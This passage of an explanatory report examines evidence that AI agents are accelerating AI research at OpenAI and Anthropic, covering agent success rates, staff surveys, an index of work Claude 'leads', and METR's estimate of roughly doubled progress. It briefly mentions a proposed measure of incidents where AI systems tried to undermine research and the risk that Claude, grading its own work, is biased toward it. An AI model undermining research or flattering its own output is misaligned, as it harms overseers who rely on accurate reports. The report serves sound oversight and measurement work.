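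The rate varies widely with the kind of work. The figures in the table all come from OpenAI's report, some directly and others through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and a Russian news article, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks.

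| Kind of work | Tasks that agents complete on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Because of this spread, the overall success rate can change even if the agents don't. If researchers divided their requests equally between monitoring and the software in the last row, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 68%. iXBT reports that OpenAI warns of such shifts. These shifts could also hide progress, because researchers may give better agents harder work.

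A 46% success rate saves less time than it suggests, because the researcher still has to describe the task and check the result. If a task takes a person three hours and failed attempts are worthless, handing it to an agent saves 1.4 hours on average, and the researcher gains nothing if describing and checking take longer than that. Checking matters because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar. But a researcher can sometimes rescue a failing attempt. In OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

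The use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. This is consistent with the monthly doubling that Emberson reports in Epoch AI's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (2026). The top tenth of users each spent at least $23,000 a day.

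By October, agents at OpenAI were working a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5 earlier. This doesn't mean OpenAI had gained the equivalent of 5.7 extra researchers for each one it employed, because agents may duplicate each other's work, fail, or do tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do.

The records contain little about research taste. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but this is weak evidence, because planning is brief even when people do it. OpenAI's staff gave more direct evidence when asked about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the company's strongest models. They said most of the key ideas came from people, although pretraining researchers had developed some with an agent. Staff also thought they were still better than the agents at choosing promising directions, though one doubted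 that this would last.

### Trading agents for chips or colleagues

OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to iXBT, 101 people answered.

A trade like this implies a productivity uplift. If a team would be as productive with agents and 60% of its staff as with all its staff and no agents, and agents multiply everyone's work by the same factor, that factor is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. The factor doesn't depend on how easily labour can replace compute, because compute is the same in both cases. An uplift of 1.67 is well below the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported in April.

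The compute answer also indicates how much chips matter to these teams. If agents multiply labour by 1.67 in the CES formula, losing 30% of compute cancels the benefit when compute has a weight of 0.59 (at an elasticity of substitution of 1) or 0.48 (at an elasticity of 0.5). In both cases, a team that kept all its people, chips and agents would make progress about 1.25 times as fast as it would without agents. The two answers aren't enough to determine which elasticity is right.

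The calculation also assumes that people and experiments are interchangeable, which makes agents seem more valuable than they are. A manager who has to give up 40% of a team would keep the best people. If the 40% who leave did only 20% of the work, the factor falls from 1.67 to 1.25. A team with good research taste would cancel its least promising experiments first, so losing 30% of its chips would reduce its useful results by less than 30%.

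The three-month limit also affects the answers. A team that has built its routines around agents would struggle for the first few weeks without them, so its answer includes the work lost while readjusting. The team might also readily give up colleagues for one quarter if those colleagues' best ideas would not have produced results until the following year. And if staff assumed that they could fall back on older agents, their answers reflect only what the newest ones add.

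Respondents did not have to give up any chips or colleagues, so they may have answered carelessly. METR had asked the workers in its survey a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the employer receives most of the value of a worker's output. OpenAI avoided that problem by asking about the team's resources. METR suggests making such choices real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

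### Research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduces an index meant to measure how much of the work AI already does. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic describes Claude as "leading", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

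Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed types of work. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude could be biased towards its own work, and could miss human help that left no written record, such as a spoken correction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

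A modest improvement in Claude, rather than a 26-fold one, could explain the jump from under 1% to 26% if many kinds of work were just below AL4 in February and all reached it within a few months. The tasks also come from a month when agents were already common, so they probably include some that staff took on only because they took little effort with agents.

The 26% is also not a speed-up. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of staff time, and Claude now did all of it instantly but helped with nothing else, Anthropic's research would be about 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. Help at AL3 would raise this figure, and time spent supervising would lower it. More importantly for research taste, the total doesn't show which parts of the work Claude leads, and leading every debugging task would have a very different effect from leading the choice of experiments.

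### Why a company gains less than its researchers report

Anthropic's estimate for the whole company is much lower than its staff's estimates for themselves. In an August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Part of the difference comes from work that passes between people. Anthropic has found that human review becomes the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Suppose each change to a program takes six hours to write and two hours for a colleague to review. A team of ten, with 80 working hours a day, completes ten changes a day. If AI makes the writing six times as fast, each change takes three hours in total and the team completes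 about 27 a day. Everyone on the team can accurately report writing code six times as fast, but the team's output is only 2.7 times as high because reviews now take up two-thirds of its time.

The 27 changes may also be worth less than 2.7 times the original ten, because the team presumably did the most valuable ones first. If the changes are experiments, they have to share the same chips. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and compute, 2.7 times the labour with the same compute makes research about 1.6 times as fast.

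However, individual reports leave out some benefits to the company. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team has stopped holding them. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent may not count the time this saves the colleague who used to help. METR notes that individual uplift also excludes research that AI does on its own and changes in how a company organises its work. The company's gain could therefore in principle exceed its researchers' gains, although Anthropic's figures suggest that bottlenecks matter more at present.

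### What else companies could measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, propose 14 measures that could fill some of these gaps. They argue that companies should track several at once because none is reliable alone. The table lists the six most directly relevant to research speed and taste.

| Measure | What the company would record | What it could help to explain |
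|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, using tracking software | Whether review has become the bottleneck |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How staff used AI to set research priorities and plan training runs | Whether models take part in problem selection |
| Use of compute | Shares for different research activities, including running AI internally | How much of the labour AI now supplies |
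| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Whether chips are replacing people |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI outputs with errors, at each level of human oversight | How much of the extra output is usable |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Whether algorithms are improving faster |

The other eight include staff surveys, the number of researchers, and incidents in which AI systems tried to undermine research.

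Data on compute use would help test Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which depends on how much companies spend on running AI researchers. The capital share is harder to interpret. It would rise if AI took over people's work, but also if chips became more expensive or the company bought more of them for larger training runs. The first explanation would be more likely if researchers also spent less time coding.

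The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring research taste. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest repeating it each time a company makes such a decision. It would still rely on self-reports, and a researcher who asks a model to comment on a plan may not know how much the answer influenced the final choice.

Companies may not want competitors to see much of this information, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures on compute, spending and high-stakes decisions confidentially, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can already make rough estimates of compute use and staff numbers from public sources.

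They also propose trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together on the same research tasks. Setting the tasks in advance would stop participants from holding back the ones where AI helps most, which was one of the problems in METR's second trial. The organisers would still have to find skilled researchers willing to work without AI.

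## Whether AI progress has measurably sped up

GovAI's measures mostly cover the inputs to AI research. Another approach is to measure its output, the models. If AI speeds up research, models should improve faster than they used to. An analyst can plot a company's benchmark scores over time, fit one line to the older models and another to the newer ones, and divide the newer slope by the older. A ratio of 2 means the company now makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

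This method also captures the benefits that individual reports leave out. But researchers can't tell from a steeper line alone what caused it, and outsiders often can't test the newest models, which matter most for the result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of this kind is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's list of the data it saw appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). The list includes scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, staff numbers, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and surveys of how much AI helped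 each team. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that its leading models up to February 2026 had gained about 13.6 points a year on this index. A rate 1.9 times as high would be about 26 points a year, though this conversion is rough because METR's baseline ends before February 2026.

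#### Why the unreleased models matter

METR's data included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and reports that their training ended between July and October.

As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. In April, Mythos scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, which put it about five months ahead of that trend. Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above the same trend.

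A single jump and a faster rate are hard to tell apart at first. After a single jump, later models stay about 6 points above the old trend line, whereas if the rate has risen 1.9-fold, the gap grows by about 12 points every year. In thezvi's view, the internal models are too far above the old line for a single jump to explain.

Adding such models can also create a false acceleration if an analyst dates them differently from the others. Suppose Anthropic releases each model two months after its training ends. If the analyst dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training, the new ones appear two months early. A year would then seem to contain 14 months of progress, giving a ratio of 1.17 even if the pace of progress hadn't changed. This error is far too small to explain a ratio of 1.9, but it would matter if the true ratio were near the bottom of METR's range.

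#### How much the result depends on the method

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which means progress has nearly tripled in speed.

The ratio is 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for why this is lower than 1.9. Anthropic's figures may understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look too impressive. Or competitors may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate what their models can do and 1.4 may be too low. Because these explanations have opposite implications, 1.4 can't simply replace 1.9.

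Based on everything METR saw, most of its team believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also thinks its estimate could be too cautious, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

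### Separating AI from other causes

METR did not expect a large acceleration. New ideas get harder to find, and progress depends partly on training larger models, so a doubled pace implies that some other input to research has grown unusually fast. The candidates are AI labour, compute, staff and an unusually good run of ideas.

METR is most confident about training compute. It found that Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but no faster than before, so this growth cannot explain why the scores rose faster. A faster expansion of experiment compute could still have sped up the scores in the same way as help from AI.

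Hiring is unlikely to be the main cause, even without Anthropic's staff figures. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, doubling the total pace requires algorithmic progress to triple. If labour has half the weight in research, experiment compute stays the same, and effective labour grows with the square root of the number of researchers, Anthropic would need 81 times as many researchers to achieve this.

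A run of good ideas is much harder to rule out, because it has happened before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI was probably not the main cause, because a year later METR's first trial found that experienced developers still worked more slowly when they used AI. This suggests that new methods can produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR measured, with little help from AI.

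METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic credited the rise in Mythos Preview's score to advances made by human researchers.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little important work entirely on its own. Their interviews and survey answers were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but also with smaller effects.

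#### What 80% means

A percentage like this can be ambiguous even when every effect is known exactly. Suppose AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast, better human ideas make it 1.25 times as fast, and together they make it twice as fast. AI's share of the increase could fairly be described as 60%, because AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.6, or as 75%, because without AI the pace would have been 1.25 instead of 2.

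AI's effect is clearer when today's pace is compared with what it would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as it was before. AI therefore makes today's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The table repeats the calculation for the ends of METR's range. The last column gives the progress multiplier, assuming that growth in training compute supplied half of earlier progress and still adds the same amount.

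| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Pace without AI | Overall speed-up from AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

If AI accounted for only half of a doubling, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.7 to 1.3. METR's uncertainty about the cause therefore affects the estimated speed-up almost as much as its uncertainty about the pace.

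#### Staff who report a twelvefold gain

In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's productivity gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

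The answers are also higher than METR's other estimates imply. If labour has half the weight in research, a progress multiplier of 2.1 means that AI makes staff about 4.6 times as productive (2.14 squared). A true twelvefold gain would give a multiplier of about 3.5. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats even that as very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

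### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

Readers can therefore compare METR's trend with the scores of released models, but they can't check the scores of Models 2 to 4, the finding about training compute or the reasons for the 80%. Forecasters also need many of the missing figures. If they knew Anthropic's yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, for example, they could narrow the current estimates, which range from 1.5 to 10 times a year.

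METR was free to share its main conclusions, and its range of 1.3 to 3 already accounts for the hidden evidence. However, METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely too much on METR's judgement.

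Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

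### Why other readings look different

Several other estimates from 2026 appear to contradict METR's. Most of them measure something else.

| Estimate | Result | How it differs from METR's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public index | Steady since 2024 | Uses the best released model from any company |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 times as fast | Measures the industry as well as Anthropic |
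| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times as fast | Leaves out some of the newest internal models |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Probably not yet twice as fast | Compares research with and without AI |
| Anthropic's September system card | No sustained doubling due to AI | Requires the doubling to last and AI to be its cause |

#### The public index

On Epoch AI's index, the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear change in that rate in 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argued that no further acceleration was visible. He also considered results flat on tests based on OpenAI's real research tasks.

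Naam wrote before METR published its findings about Anthropic's internal models, so his argument uses different evidence. The two sets of evidence should converge as Anthropic releases those models or their successors. If Anthropic's public models keep improving at the old rate for another year, METR's estimate will look too high.

An index of the world's best model can also keep rising at the same rate while one company speeds up. Suppose Anthropic's best model is 5 points behind a competitor whose scores rise by 14 points a year. If Anthropic speeds up from 10 points a year to 19, it progresses 1.9 times as fast but takes a year to catch up. Until then, the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year.

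A moderate acceleration would be hard to see in the public scores. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of about 7 points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, the best model would be only 5.6 points above the old trend after a year. Combining many models reduces this uncertainty, but only a few of them are recent enough to show a change in the last few months.

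More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If a company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old. If it switches to monthly releases, the average age falls to half a month, so the public gains two and a half months of progress even though research is no faster. Epoch AI tests for this by both carrying each record score forward until the next one and drawing a straight line between successive records.

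The measured speedup also depends on the choice of tasks. Todd believes Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding than Epoch's. If so, a company that uses coding agents to build better coding agents could show a much larger speedup on Anthropic's index than on Epoch's.

Todd also looks at revenue, which does not depend on benchmarks. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share increases, even if each company's growth rate stays the same. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt new tools, so it is weak evidence about the speed of research.

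#### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's August risk report and METR's assessment can both be right. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, while METR compared the current pace of progress with the past pace. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's estimate is also about two months newer.

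Anthropic was not very sure of its August conclusion. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further improvement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR (2026) had been more critical of the February report, saying in May that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before AI could do all of it.

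The current threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), is met if two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it is plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

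Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. Based on the public version, she believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious a few days earlier, writing in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The disagreement is partly about the baseline. METR compared October 2026 with the average rate over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, a doubling by METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold increase by the policy's. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to capabilities overall. On the other hand, the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause, and Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one yet.

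In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic applied a stricter test and found no sustained doubling due to AI, although it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The later system card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 within six weeks therefore mostly reflects what each estimate included, and is weak evidence of how much research sped up in those weeks.

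McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to the policy. That analysis could show which baseline Anthropic uses, even if the company keeps the underlying data secret.

### Whether the faster pace will continue

According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year before METR's assessment came out. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its lower figure is 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. The assessment is therefore good evidence against his forecast but doesn't rule it out.

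METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, and found no sign of a major one in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted these details, so other researchers can't use them to estimate how easily labour replaces compute.

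Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's headline ratio compares the slopes of two periods. It shows that the newer one is faster, but not whether the acceleration compounds, because a rate that doubled and then stayed constant could give the same ratio as one that is still rising. METR did see signs that some growth rates had increased further, but the public can't assess how strong those signs are.

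The pace of progress can also double when AI's contribution is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a feedback loop that falls well short of sustaining itself but would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.3 times as fast. That is close to the multiplier of 2.1 implied by METR's central estimates. A stronger loop would also reach that multiplier before exceeding it, so it would take several more months of data to tell the two loops apart.

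Those data may be harder to interpret than the current ones. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already too easy for Mythos Preview in April, which made its score less certain. Few tests and models link the internal results to public ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models. When models already score near the maximum on a benchmark, a much better model may gain only a point or two, so a real acceleration can look like a slowdown.
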